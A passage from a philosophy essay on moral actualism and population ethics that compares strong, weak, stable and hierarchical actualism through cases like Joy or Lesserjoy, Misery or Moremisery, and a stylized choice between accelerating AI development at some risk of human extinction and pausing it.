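| Judged by results | Wrong (0 against 10) | Right (104 against 10) | Right (100 against 14 or 0) |

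The biggest change is in the column where acceleration succeeds. The people born after a successful acceleration would not have existed if we had paused, so Pause is now worth only the 10 it would have given existing people. Judged by expected value at these odds, each option is right if we choose it, as was the case when extinction was certain. Whether Accelerate is right no longer depends on whether it succeeds.

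At higher risks of extinction, whether Accelerate is right once again depends on how the gamble turns out. With a 50% risk, it is wrong if everyone dies (7 against 10) and right if it works (52 against 10). Even with a 90% risk, it is right if it works (10.4 against 10). A generation could take a 90% chance of killing everyone and, if humanity survived, would have done what it was obligated to do, because its descendants would owe their existence to the gamble. Judging Accelerate by its actual results doesn't avoid this problem, since the comparison after a success is 104 against 10 whatever the risk was. I think this is a more serious objection to strong actualism than any that depends on extinction being certain.

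Non-identity also weakens a limit on the argument in cases where extinction is certain. When Accelerate gave existing people 12, adding one child, Ben, was enough to make it wrong, because he would have 1 under Accelerate and 8 under Pause. That assumed he would be born either way. If a different child would be born under Pause, then Ben's nine years, if they are worth having, count in favour of Accelerate, even though it will kill him. If Accelerate is chosen, the totals to compare are then 13 for Accelerate and 10 for Pause, instead of 13 and 18.

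### Joy or Lesserjoy

Spencer and Chappell argued over a choice between creating Joy and creating Lesserjoy, who would be less happy. The choice affects nobody else, and it raises the question of identity without involving extinction or risk. According to what Spencer calls the "improvement claim", we are obligated to create Joy whatever we in fact do. Strong actualism conflicts with this claim because it obligates us to create whichever of the two we do create.

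Spencer accepts that one drawback of the person-affecting intuition is that it requires rejecting the improvement claim, but he thinks the claim is more doubtful than people usually presume. He concedes that other non-identity cases, including Parfit's depletion case, have more intuitive support, but sets them aside because they involve considerations other than people's interests. This limits his defence, because Accelerate looks much more like depletion than like a choice between two strangers with nobody else involved.

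One of Spencer's arguments against the improvement claim appeals to hindsight. If we have created Lesserjoy, he argues, we should be glad, all things considered, that we did. Someone who takes $5 when she could have had $10 may be glad of the $5 but should still regret her choice, whereas he thinks we should not regret creating Lesserjoy. If the improvement claim were true, we could rightly be glad of a choice we knew beforehand was wrong. Spencer finds that odd, but it may be quite ordinary, as the example of the recklessly conceived child showed.

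His other argument is that the improvement claim conflicts with the procreation asymmetry. Suppose we make two separate decisions, one about creating Joy and one about creating Lesserjoy. The asymmetry implies that we may leave Joy uncreated, and that we may create Lesserjoy. It would be puzzling if we could not do both. Spencer turns this into a proof with two principles:

1. Weak Independent Agglomeration concerns two separate decisions. If one option is permissible if chosen whatever we do in the other decision, and the same is true of an option in the other decision, then taking both together is permissible if chosen. Not creating Joy and creating Lesserjoy meet this condition. So when we can create both people, either one or neither, creating only Lesserjoy is permissible if chosen.
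2. Self-Conditional Alpha concerns removing options. If an option is permissible if chosen from a larger set, it is still permissible if chosen after we take some of the other options away. We take away creating both and creating neither. The options left are creating only Joy and creating only Lesserjoy, which is the original case. So creating Lesserjoy is permissible if chosen, and the improvement claim is false.

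The proof is valid, but Spencer acknowledges that both principles are open to doubt. He credits Hare with the worry that the agglomeration principle may be incompatible with incommensurability, which arises when neither of two things is better and they are not exactly equal. For example, a museum might own a painting and a fossil, neither of which is better than the other, even if we make one of them slightly better or worse. The museum may swap its painting for a fossil slightly worse than its own, and it may swap its fossil for a painting slightly worse than its own. Each swap is permissible whether or not the museum makes the other. But if it makes both, it ends up with a worse painting and a worse fossil, which is plainly a mistake.

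A defender of the improvement claim can say the same about creating people. Perhaps a happy person existing is neither better nor worse than nobody existing, even if we make that person's life slightly happier. Then we may choose not to create Joy, and we may create Lesserjoy, but doing both replaces a happier life with a less happy one.

Self-Conditional Alpha is also less secure than it looks. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives a case with three options. In X, Adam lives alone with welfare 100. In Y, Adam, Eve and Cain each have 105. In Z, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125. In pairwise choices, we should prefer Y to X, since Adam gains and the others have good lives, and Z to Y, since the same people exist and do better on average. But on a view that forbids adding happy people at any cost to those who exist anyway, we should prefer X to Z. Each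 option therefore loses to one of the others. So either none of the three is permissible when all are available, or a permissible one becomes impermissible when we remove an option, contrary to Alpha.

Strong actualism with totals doesn't produce this cycle. An option that has the highest value in its own row is permissible if chosen, and removing other options can't change that. So Spencer's principles suit an actualist well, but people who explain the asymmetry differently have reasons to reject one or the other. The proof shows that an actualist can coherently deny the improvement claim, but it gives little support to the more surprising part of the actualist verdict, that if we create Lesserjoy, creating Joy would have been wrong.

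### Risk to people who may never exist

Hare holds that the fate of someone who never exists can sometimes matter. This bears directly on non-identity, because he means whoever would have existed in your place. We could apply his view to whole generations by asking, after a successful acceleration, how the next generation would have fared under Pause, whoever its members had been. The answer is 90, which returns us to the comparison of 93.6 with 100.

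Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, discusses benefits that we can't trace to anyone in particular. Some wrongs have an obvious victim, such as someone we feed contaminated meat or whose S.O.S. we ignore. Hare asks whether we can console ourselves for not giving to charity with the thought that no person is worse off as a result. A small cut in extinction risk raises a similar question. Nobody could identify the person it saved, even among people alive today, but it would be odd if that alone removed the reason to reduce the risk.

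Thomas looks for a theory of the asymmetry that can handle risk, and shows that several obvious ways of measuring harm to a possible person fail. Suppose Eve would have welfare of 100 if a coin landed heads or tails, and minus 1 if it landed on its edge. If only harms count, the tiny chance of a slightly bad life makes it wrong to create her. Since anyone might have a bad life, this would rule out having children. Comparing Eve's expected welfare under each option, with non-existence counted as zero, implies that failing to create a happy person harms her, which brings us close to total utilitarianism. Comparing her expected welfare on the assumption that she exists would favour creating her for certain with a life at minus 10 over a tiny chance of creating her at minus 11. Thomas tentatively favours the principle that creating additional people is permissible but not required if they would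 have good lives in expectation.

He is less sure about another case. We can choose an option that creates Eve at level 1 if a coin lands heads and no one otherwise, or one that creates her at level 10 if it lands tails and no one otherwise. Choosing the first option seems gratuitous. But if we knew how the coin would land, the asymmetry would permit that choice whether it was heads or tails, because Eve could exist under only one of the options. It is hard to see how not knowing the outcome could make the choice wrong.

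Thomas argues that this case and cases like Joy or Lesserjoy should get parallel verdicts, partly because we can describe the same possible people in different ways. Suppose we must create either Eve at 1 or a different person at 10, and we call these two people "Ann" and "Bea" without knowing which is which. From our point of view, creating Eve gives Ann and Bea each a half chance of existing at 1, while creating the other person gives each a half chance of existing at 10. A choice between certain outcomes now looks like a gamble for each of them. Thomas admits that this redescription is suspicious, but thinks that anyone who rejects it has to explain what is wrong with it.

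The parallel challenges Spencer's view, because if we may create Lesserjoy, it seems that we may also give Eve a chance of a worse life instead of an equal chance of a much better one. Strong actualism treats the two cases differently if it judges interests by expected value. If we give Eve the chance of a life worth 1 and she is born, her interests favoured the chance of a life worth 10, which had an expected value of 5 rather than 0.5, whereas Lesserjoy's interests never favour creating Joy.

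In a talk on the paper, Thomas sketches a theory on which improving future lives matters even when it changes who will live them. To compare two options, the theory first weighs the effects on people who exist under both. It then compares the welfare of people who exist only under one option with that of people who exist only under the other, up to the size of the smaller group. Any surplus people count only if their lives are bad. Under risk, the theory uses expected numbers of people and expected total welfare.

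On this theory, existing people have an expected welfare of 12.6 under Accelerate and 10 under Pause. Accelerate produces nine-tenths as many later people as Pause in expectation, and their expected total is 81. The matching nine-tenths under Pause would also have 81, and the remaining tenth don't count because their lives would be good. Accelerate is therefore better by 2.6, whether or not the same people would be born and whatever we choose. But if success gave later people a total of only 85, their expected total would fall to 76.5 and Pause would be better. So a theory can recommend a 10% risk of extinction without its verdict depending on what we choose, while still giving weight to how well later people live.

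These calculations all treat a gamble as worth its expected value. Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew have suggested that when our choices affect other people, we should take account of their attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that our choices also affect who will exist to have those attitudes. In their example, you can have a child in your twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up to dislike risk. Or you can have a different child in your thirties who is certain to be merely satisfied, and who will grow up to like risk. On Buchak and Pettigrew's suggestion, whichever child you have, you should have had the other, because the first child's dislike of risk favours waiting and the second child's liking for risk favours having a child earlier.

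## Choices that condemn themselves and the revised forms of actualism

In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, whichever child the parent has, the parent should have had the other one. Strong actualism gives similar verdicts in cases without a gamble, where the people we might create would have miserable lives. These cases, more than questions about extinction, led philosophers to look for a better version of the view.

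### Misery or Nothing

Alongside the case of Joy, Spencer discusses one in which we are deciding whether to create Misery, who would lead a miserable life. Again, our choice affects nobody else. If we put the value of her life at −5, the grid looks like this:

| | Value of creating Misery | Value of creating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| If we create Misery | −5 | 0 |
| If we create nobody | 0 | 0 |

If we create Misery, she exists, and never existing would have been better for her, so we ought to have created nobody, which seems right. But if we create nobody, Misery's interests don't count and the two options tie. Strong actualism then implies that creating her would have been permissible. Creating Misery is therefore elusively permissible, meaning that it is permissible only if we don't do it.

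Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain, and decide for that reason not to have one. Strong actualism implies that they did nothing wrong, but also that they had no obligation to refrain. Spencer thinks this is a clear mistake, even though nobody can ever act on the permission. In hindsight, creating Misery looks like a bad choice whether or not we made it. Following Harman, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) similarly object in *The Parent Trap* that whether it is wrong to create a miserable person shouldn't depend on which world turns out to be actual.

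The failure is awkward because several actualists, including Parsons, adopted the view to explain the procreation asymmetry. Spencer takes the asymmetry to be that if we don't create Joy, not creating her is permissible, and if we don't create Misery, not creating her is obligatory. Strong actualism implies the claim about Joy but contradicts the claim about Misery.

### Wrong whichever person we create

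Things get worse when creating nobody is not an option. In Misery or Equalmisery, we must create one of two people, whose lives would be equally miserable:

| | Value of creating Misery | Value of creating Equalmisery |
|---|---|---|
| If we create Misery | −5 | 0 |
| If we create Equalmisery | 0 | −5 |

Only the person we create counts, and she would have been better off if we had created the other person. So whoever we create, we ought to have created the other. Spencer calls this a weak dilemma, a choice in which some option is permissible but no option is permissible if chosen.

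A choice between two ways of developing AI could have the same structure. Suppose a pause is no longer possible, and a government must choose between a path to permanent dictatorship and a path to endless war between automated armies. People alive today would have a total welfare of 10 on either path. Later people would have miserable lives, totalling −40 under the dictatorship and −60 in the war, and none of them would exist on both paths. If the government chooses the dictatorship, actual people have a total of −30 and would have had 10 on the other path, so it ought to have chosen the war. If it chooses the war, actual people have −50 and would have had 10 on the other path, so it ought to have chosen the dictatorship. If the same later people would exist on both paths, the dictatorship would be the right choice, at −30 against −50.

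Hare and Krister Bykvist treat weak dilemmas as a reason to reject strong actualism. In a passage Spencer quotes, Hare says that in such a dilemma you are "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do". Before you decide, you already know that the action you will take is wrong and the other is right. You could take the other action, but if you did, it would be wrong.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not in itself paradoxical for an act's moral status to depend on whether we perform it. He objects specifically to cases in which you are "damned if you do, damned if you don't". In an ordinary moral dilemma, he says, every available act is wrong, whereas in these cases some available act is always right. He calls this cold comfort, because you still cannot act in a way that complies with the theory.

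Philosophers have since classified these cases more finely. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, had distinguished obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available act is permissible. He argued that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against the possibility of prohibition dilemmas. Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, added variance dilemmas, in which at least one act is not wrong and no two incompatible acts are both obligatory, but each act would be wrong if we performed it. In his later paper on actualism, Gustafsson puts Hare's examples in this class, and Misery or Equalmisery belongs there too.

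Gustafsson proposes a Principle of Satisfiability, according to which, in any choice between finitely many acts, at least one would not be wrong if we performed it. He argues that a moral theory should ideally guide us, and that it can't do so if we can't comply with it. Every variance dilemma violates this principle. A prohibition dilemma need not violate it if what is permissible can depend on what we do, because every option might be wrong as things stand even though one of them would have been right if we had chosen it.

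Gustafsson argues that ordinary consequentialism, like actualism, violates the principle if it judges acts by what would result from them. Suppose you selfishly become an investment banker and keep the money, when you would have done more good as a volunteer, so banking was wrong. If you had volunteered, though, you would have been a more altruistic person, and it would then have been true that as a banker you would have given your money away and done even more good. So volunteering would have been wrong too. This example depends on disputed assumptions about what would have been true if you had chosen differently. Actualists have a harder time avoiding the problem, because strong actualism runs into weak dilemmas even on Spencer's simpler assumption that each option leads to one fixed outcome.

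### Judging each option by the people it would create

We could repair strong actualism by changing the values in the grid. We might apply the person-affecting idea only to good lives, so that failing to create Joy makes nothing worse, but creating Misery would have been worse even if she never exists. Spencer finds this distinction between positive and negative value mysterious, and doesn't see why the person-affecting idea should apply to one and not the other. He keeps the values as they are and rejects Maximization, the rule that derives permissions from values.

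Weak actualism, which Hare also named, uses a different rule, Self-Conditional Maximization. On this rule, an option is permissible if and only if it would have the highest value if we chose it. We test each option using only its own row. Creating Misery fails because its row has −5 for creating her and 0 for creating nobody. Creating nobody passes because the options tie in its row. So we are obligated not to create Misery. In Joy or Nothing, both options pass. There is no normative variance, because the results never depend on which option we actually choose.

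This explains both halves of the asymmetry with a very simple rule. But Campbell and Kaczmarek doubt that the view is still a form of actualism. If we create nobody, creating Misery would have been wrong because of how it would have been for Misery, who never exists, so they rename the view "Conditional Maximization". But someone who came to actualism through Quine's doubts about merely possible people needn't reject it, because the rule can be stated as a claim about what would have been true if we had acted differently. If we had created a miserable person, there would have been someone with a complaint.

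A more serious difficulty is that weak actualism makes both options wrong in Misery or Equalmisery. This turns the case from a variance dilemma into a prohibition dilemma, which hardly helps the person choosing, since either option would still be wrong if chosen. Gustafsson also objects that weak actualism violates compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow every option to be forbidden.

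Spencer rejects weak actualism for a different reason. It implies that even a couple who create Joy were free not to, which he denies. Campbell and Kaczmarek find this verdict plausible, and many people would agree with them. Both views permit people to create Joy and permit them not to, so the disagreement is only about how to judge an option that nobody took.

### Stable actualism and the Stability principle

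Spencer's own view, stable actualism, assesses each option by both the row for the choice we actually make and the option's own row. An option "stably maximizes value" if it has the highest value in both rows. According to Stable Maximization, if any option stably maximizes value, the permissible options are exactly those that do.

In Misery or Nothing, suppose we create nobody. The two options tie in the row for creating nobody, but creating Misery fails the double test because it doesn't have the highest value in its own row. Creating nobody passes, so it is obligatory. Creating nobody is still obligatory if we create Misery, because it has the highest value in both rows. In Joy or Nothing, the double test changes none of strong actualism's verdicts.

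Spencer defends the double test with a general principle about permission, which he calls Stability, in reply to those who might suspect that he designed the test just to get these results. According to Stability, if a fact makes an option permissible, that fact would still hold if we chose the option. The fact that supposedly makes it permissible to create Misery is that no actual person would be worse off for it. If we created her, this would no longer be true. So it can't make creating her permissible, because nobody could ever act on the permission.

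Spencer thinks the same principle applies to beliefs. Suppose he has always been honest, and his evidence makes it likely that he would be a good politician. Suppose also that believing oneself to be a good politician is strong evidence of being a bad one. As soon as he formed the belief, his evidence would count against it. It seems he is not permitted to believe it, even though it is now likely to be true.

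He also finds a parallel in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, a well-known decision problem. Pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, and Paul would like to live in a world without them, though not at the cost of his own life. Paul is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, but he is also convinced that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing therefore has the higher expected value only while he is confident that he won't press, and it doesn't seem rational for him to press. Several decision theorists have responded by requiring that an option still have the highest expected value on the supposition that we choose it.

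To prove that elusive permission is impossible, Spencer combines Stability with two other premises. The first, Necessitation, is that a fact that makes an option permissible guarantees that the option is permissible. The second is that there are no brute elusive permissions, which means that if an option is elusively permissible, some fact makes it so. Suppose that an option we don't choose is elusively permissible. Some fact makes it permissible. By Stability, that fact would still have held if we had chosen the option, so by Necessitation, the option would still have been permissible. But an elusively permissible option would have been impermissible if we had chosen it, which is a contradiction.

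The proof is valid, and Stability is the premise most open to doubt. Necessitation is an instance of a widely accepted claim about how facts explain other facts, and a brute permission that varied with our choices would be hard to make sense of. A strong actualist could still reject Stability by denying that every permission must be one we can act on. If calling an unchosen option permissible means only that it would have been no worse for actual people, then nobody needs to be able to act on the permission. This reply is less attractive the more we expect a theory of permissibility to guide our choices.

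Stability rules out elusive permission but allows attractive permission. A fact that makes an option permissible has to hold if we choose that option, but it needn't hold if we choose another. If we create nobody, this is permissible because creating Joy would have been better for no actual person. That fact wouldn't have held if we had created her, but then we wouldn't have needed permission to create nobody.

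Chappell had already reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, he argues that we can coherently give less weight to Joy's interest in existing, because if we then don't create her, we gain no new reason for regret. But if we give less weight to Misery's interest in not existing and create her, she becomes actual, and we lose our reason for giving her interests less weight. He had earlier proposed a principle against choices we can predict we will have reason to regret. He accepts Stability but combines it with his modest partiality towards actual people instead of Spencer's stricter person-affecting view.

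### Choosing between two miserable lives

Stable actualism is incomplete, because sometimes no option passes the double test. In Misery or Moremisery, we must create either Misery, whose life we again value at −5, or Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. We can put hers at −10:

| | Value of creating Misery | Value of creating Moremisery |
|---|---|---|
| If we create Misery | −5 | 0 |
| If we create Moremisery | 0 | −10 |

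Neither option has the highest value in its own row. Strong actualism implies that if we create Misery, we ought to have created Moremisery, which Spencer regards as clearly false. Stable actualism implies nothing about this case, and he offers two ways to complete it.

Hardline actualism makes the double test necessary for permissibility, so if no option passes, every option is wrong. Spencer thinks this is defensible in Misery or Equalmisery, because whichever person we create, our choice is bad for her and better for no actual person. He contrasts this with Sophie's choice, in which a mother must decide which of her two children will be killed, but her choice is at least better for the child she saves. He therefore thinks that Misery or Equalmisery is a stronger reason than Sophie's choice to believe in real moral dilemmas.

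Hierarchical actualism uses the double test when some option passes it, and otherwise tells us to minimize regret. By "regret", Spencer means a quantity and not a feeling. The regret of an option is the gap, in its own row, between its value and the highest value:

regret of a = (highest value in row a) − V_a(a)

The regret for creating Misery is 0 − (−5) = 5, and for creating Moremisery it is 0 − (−10) = 10. Hierarchical actualism therefore requires us to create Misery, whichever of the two we in fact create. In Misery or Equalmisery, both regrets are 5, so both options are permissible. For the government choosing between dictatorship and war, the regrets are 40 and 60, so it ought to choose the dictatorship.

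| View | Verdict in Misery or Moremisery |
|---|---|
| Strong actualism | Whoever we create, we ought to have created the other |
| Weak actualism | Both options are wrong |
| Stable actualism | No verdict |
| Hardline actualism | Both options are wrong |
| Hierarchical actualism | We ought to create Misery |

Chappell prefers the hierarchical version, since his own principle against predictably regrettable choices gives no guidance when we will regret every option. That version seems better to me too. Suppose somebody had to create either a person who would suffer for a year or a different person who would suffer for fifty. A theory that called both options equally impermissible would ignore the most important fact about the choice, which is that the second option is much worse. Spencer doesn't commit to either version. He isn't sure that stable actualism can be plausibly completed, because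 a full moral theory would also have to deal with equality and the standard puzzles of population ethics.

Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, keeps strong actualism as an account of objective permissibility. Someone who is still deciding doesn't know which world is actual, so they also need an account of subjective permissibility. Cohen treats objective permissibility as a matter of degree. For each option, we work out how permissible it would be if we chose it, then choose the option with the highest expected degree of permissibility. If we create Misery, we should expect actual people to be worse off than they could have been, so creating her is subjectively impermissible.

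Cohen assesses each option on the supposition that we choose it, which avoids a loop in our reasoning. Suppose I think there is a 50% chance that I will create Misery. Then there is a 50% chance that creating her is objectively impermissible, so it seems that I shouldn't do it. But once I decide against it, I become more confident that Misery will never exist, and so more confident that creating her is permissible. This strengthens the case for creating her, and the reasoning starts again.

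Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that Cohen's account may give useful guidance. For example, it favours creating the less miserable of two miserable people. They still find the underlying view troubling, because someone who follows the account's guidance in such a case knows that her choice is objectively wrong and that the alternative is objectively permissible.

### What the repaired views imply about extinction

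In the earlier example where Accelerate leads to certain extinction, Accelerate is worth 12 and Pause is worth 10 if we accelerate. If we pause, Accelerate is worth 12 and Pause is worth 100. Whichever option we choose has the higher value, so it is already permissible and there is no elusiveness to remove.

| View | If we accelerate | If we pause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak actualism | Both options are permissible | Both options are permissible |
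| Stable actualism | Accelerate is obligatory | Pause is obligatory |
| Hardline actualism | Accelerate is obligatory | Pause is obligatory |
| Hierarchical actualism | Accelerate is obligatory | Pause is obligatory |

The hardline and hierarchical versions differ from stable actualism only when no option passes the double test. Here the chosen option always passes, so all three versions agree. They also give the same verdicts as strong actualism, including that a gamble with a 90% risk of extinction was right if humanity survives and different people are born as a result.

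Stable actualism permits us to accelerate only if we are in fact going to, whereas weak actualism permits it whatever we are going to do. Weak actualism's permission is therefore not self-justifying, and people debating the choice in advance could rely on it without predicting their own behaviour. A generation that paused would have done nothing wrong, but it would also have been permitted to accelerate, even though the later people it brought into existence had 90 to lose. In this respect, weak actualism is more permissive about extinction than the view it was supposed to improve on.

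The repairs do change the verdict in the earlier example where existing people have 12 either way and Pause leads to miserable later lives. Strong actualism implied that pausing was elusively permissible there. All the repaired views in the table imply that pausing would be wrong and that we ought to accelerate, whatever we actually do.

Cohen's account is harder to apply, because the result depends on how we measure degrees of permissibility. If we compare total well-being within each row, neither option falls short and both are subjectively permissible. But Cohen says his rule, as formulated, gives the same verdicts as Michael McDermott's Harm Minimization. On that theory, the harm to a person is the gap between their well-being and the most that any available option would have given them. Accelerate does no harm, because it gives the only people who exist the best they could have had.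 Pause harms existing people by 2 and does not harm later people. On this measure, a generation still deciding ought, subjectively, to accelerate, even though Pause would be objectively obligatory if chosen.

### How a worse option can rule out extinction

Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that all these views fail when we add a third option. In their example, Wilma can remain childless or have a child, Pebbles. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make Pebbles miserable, but having even a miserable child would fulfil Wilma's emotional needs. She could also take a very costly cure before having Pebbles, who would then be happy.

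| | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | Never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma remains childless, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off having Pebbles without the cure (12 rather than 10). So remaining childless is wrong if she chooses it. Having Pebbles without the cure is also wrong if chosen, because Pebbles then counts too, and their total of 11 is lower than the 12 they would have had with the cure. Only taking the cure is permissible if chosen. The regret is 2 for remaining childless, 1 for having Pebbles without the cure and 0 for having her with it, so hierarchical actualism requires Wilma to take the cure and have a child, even though this leaves her 8 worse off. According to hardline actualism, if she remains childless, all three options are wrong.

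This is very odd for theories that were supposed to explain why we need not create happy people. Wilma would have been free to remain childless if her only alternative had been to take the cure. She loses that freedom because she also has the option of treating a child badly. Campbell and Kaczmarek consider the reply that Wilma may give extra weight to her own interests, but point out that the verdict seems just as odd if someone else makes the choice and Wilma only bears the burden. Spencer acknowledges a verdict with the same structure in one of Melinda Roberts's cases, where hierarchical actualism could require us to create a second person and leave both at 5, even though the first could have lived alone at 10.

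The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose we could also choose Plunder, a way of developing AI that would give existing people 14 but make later people miserable, with a total of −50. The later people under Plunder would be different people from those under Pause.

| | Value of Accelerate | Value of Pause | Value of Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| If we accelerate | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| If we pause | 12 | 100 | 14 |
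| If we plunder | 12 | 10 | −36 |

Accelerate no longer has the highest value in its own row, because existing people would have done better under Plunder. So it is wrong if chosen on strong actualism and on every repaired view that yields a verdict. The regrets are 2 for Accelerate, 0 for Pause and 48 for Plunder, and hierarchical actualism requires Pause whichever option we choose. Weak actualism also permits only Pause.

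Someone who wants to prevent extinction will welcome the verdict, but the reason for it is poor. Accelerate has become wrong only because we could have benefited from doing something terrible to our descendants. If Plunder gave existing people 11 instead of 14, Accelerate would again be obligatory if we chose it. Whether we may bring about human extinction surely doesn't depend on whether existing people could gain slightly more from an atrocity.

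Campbell and Kaczmarek consider two further ways to complete stable actualism that would let Wilma remain childless. No Dilemmas Actualism permits every option when none passes the double test. Under No Regrets Actualism, one option defeats another if it has the highest value in the other's row and the other does not. When no option passes the double test, the view permits only options defeated by an option that is itself defeated. Wilma may then remain childless, because having Pebbles without the cure defeats childlessness but is itself defeated by taking the cure.

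Both proposals fail in a simpler case. Suppose Wilma can either create nobody or make herself slightly better off by creating a child who will live in agony. Each option defeats the other, and neither passes the double test, so both proposals permit her to create the child. For the same reason, both would permit us to choose Plunder if we did choose it. Campbell and Kaczmarek leave open whether some other completion could avoid all these results.

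### Whether the remaining permission counts against the repairs

Spencer accepts that the choice not to create Joy is self-justifying, and he designed stable actualism to keep that result while removing the permission to create Misery. Stable actualism also keeps the permission to accelerate, because that permission rests on the same kind of fact, namely that the people who would have benefited from the other option never exist. An actualist who accepts the verdict about Joy could say that extinction is the same choice on a larger scale.

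But the verdict about Joy rests on an intuition, and few people have the same intuition about a generation that ends humanity for a small gain to itself, even if nobody dies early. Spencer rejects strong actualism partly because its verdicts about particular cases are unbelievable, so he can't consistently dismiss the judgement about extinction just because it concerns a particular case. He could say that this judgement reflects values other than people's interests. But if it persists when we consider only the good lives that later people would have had, it counts against stable actualism as much as against strong actualism.

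We might try to remove the permission by strengthening Stability, so that a fact can make an option permissible only if that fact would hold whatever we chose. An option would then need the highest value in every row. Cohen considers a similar rule, on which we may do only what is permissible relative to every world we are choosing between, but sets it aside as less plausible than moral actualism. In Joy or Nothing, only creating Joy has the highest value in both rows, so we would be obligated to create her whatever we did. That gives up the half of the asymmetry that actualism explains best. Neither Accelerate nor Pause has the highest value in both rows, so both would be wrong, including the one that saves humanity.

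The difficulty lies in the values, which all the revised forms of actualism leave unchanged. Weak, stable, hardline and hierarchical actualism use different rules to get from values to permissions, but any rule that permits the option with the highest value in both the actual row and that option's own row will permit us to accelerate if we do. An actualist who keeps such a rule can avoid that result only by counting the interests of people who never exist or by giving weight to something other than people's interests.

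## Whether permissibility may depend on what the agent does

Strong actualism and Spencer's stable version both permit us to accelerate only if we actually do. An opponent could set aside how these views count people and object that what we may do can't depend on what we actually do. If that is right, making a choice can never justify it, and we can know this without looking closely at extinction.

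### The case for normative invariance

The opponent appeals to normative invariance. Howard-Snyder (2008), in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!*, formulates this as the claim that an action's moral status does not depend on whether anyone performs it. Gustafsson, citing Erik Carlson, states a stronger version, in which the status of any act available to us in a situation does not depend on which of the available acts we perform. The difference can matter when there are three options, because the stronger version also implies that Accelerate has the same status whether we choose Pause or the third option instead.

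H. A. Prichard relied on a similar idea in 1932. He took it to be obvious that an obligation to do something can't depend on our doing it. But if being obligatory were a property of the act, the act would have to exist to have it, and an act that nobody performs doesn't exist. Prichard concluded that the obligation belongs to the person, who exists whether or not she does what she ought to do. Carlson discussed normative variance at length in 1995 and credited Wlodek Rabinowicz with both the idea and its name.

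John Broome used the principle to argue against actualism. In a passage Spencer quotes, Broome finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does", and thinks this is enough to cast severe doubt on the view. Spencer also lists Narveson among the opponents of normative variance, even though Narveson gave the person-affecting intuition its best-known slogan.

Broome is appealing to an understandable intuition. We usually ask whether we may do something in order to decide whether to do it, so we expect there to be an answer before we decide. We also don't let people defend what they did by pointing out that they did it. A driver who has blocked a hospital entrance can't defend himself by saying that blocking it would have been wrong if he had parked elsewhere, but was fine given that he didn't.

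The actualist's defence is less crude than the driver's. The actualist cites the fact that nobody exists who would have been better off under Pause, and this fact happens to depend on our choice.

Invariance may rule out too much, however. Ordinary consequentialism also violates it in Gustafsson's case of the investment banker, and he doesn't find such violations very worrying as long as there is always some act we could perform without doing wrong. Howard-Snyder rebuts arguments for the principle, offers five counterexamples, and concludes that any version modified to avoid them would no longer have any interest or power.

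The principle would also do less to rule out extinction than an opponent might hope. Presentism and weak actualism both satisfy it, yet when extinction is certain, presentism still requires us to accelerate and weak actualism permits us to. So an actualist who found Broome's remark convincing could switch to weak actualism and end up with a broader permission than before.

### The deliberation objection

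Bykvist, who defends the possibility of normative variance, nevertheless sets out an argument for invariance that doesn't depend on finding variance implausible. Carlson had made a similar one. It starts from the use we make of moral theories:

1. We use a theory as a guide by applying it while we are deciding what to do.
2. If permissibility depends on what we do, we have to know whether we will perform an act before we can tell whether it is permissible.
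3. If we believe that we will perform it, we have settled the question, and there is no point in deliberating further.
4. If we believe that we won't perform it, we no longer regard it as a serious possibility, so again there is no point in deliberating.
5. So by the time we know enough to apply the theory, we have nothing left to decide.

Suppose a cabinet tries to set its AI policy by strong actualism. It needs to find out whether Cleo will be born, since her claims count only if she will. But she will be born only if the cabinet decides to pause.

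The third and fourth steps are a little too strong. A smoker can be almost sure that he will have a cigarette this evening and still think hard about whether to have one. He has predicted his choice from what he usually does, but he hasn't made it yet. This doesn't help the actualist much, though, because such predictions seem to be the wrong thing to reason from. If the cabinet noticed that it usually gives in to industry, inferred that it would accelerate, and concluded that Cleo's claims didn't count, we would think it had misused what it knew about itself.

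Spencer accepts that normative variance gets in the way of deliberation but doesn't think this is a reason to reject it. In his view, the point of deliberating is to avoid impermissible options, and we can do that without predicting our choice. We go through the options and strike out each one that would be impermissible if we chose it. Some of the remaining options may in fact be impermissible because we are not going to choose them, but whichever one we choose will be permissible.

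We will also never strike out a permissible option, provided that no option is elusively permissible, meaning permissible but such that it would be impermissible if we chose it. Spencer's Stability principle rules out such options. Strong actualism allows them, so if we must create one of two equally miserable people, the procedure strikes out both options even though one is permissible.

In Joy or Nothing, the procedure strikes out neither option. Spencer thinks this is exactly right, and compares our position to that of Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally good bales of hay. The donkey can't choose a bale by sound deliberation alone, so it also needs an act of will. So do we, if we haven't decided whether to create Joy.

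Several philosophers who read Spencer's paper raised a related question about reasons. It is natural to think that a fact can be a reason for an act only if sound reasoning could lead a person from the fact to the act. Spencer thinks that attractive permission meets this condition. If we create nobody, then creating nobody was as good for actual people as anything else we could have done, and that fact could have been our reason.

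The same goes for a cabinet that reasons, "Nobody who would have gained from a pause will ever exist, so we may accelerate." If the cabinet acts on this argument, its premise is true. But while the cabinet is undecided, it has no grounds for accepting the premise, and it could get them only by making up its mind for some other reason. The argument could then reassure the ministers about their decision, but it couldn't have led them to it.

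### From one happy child to all later generations

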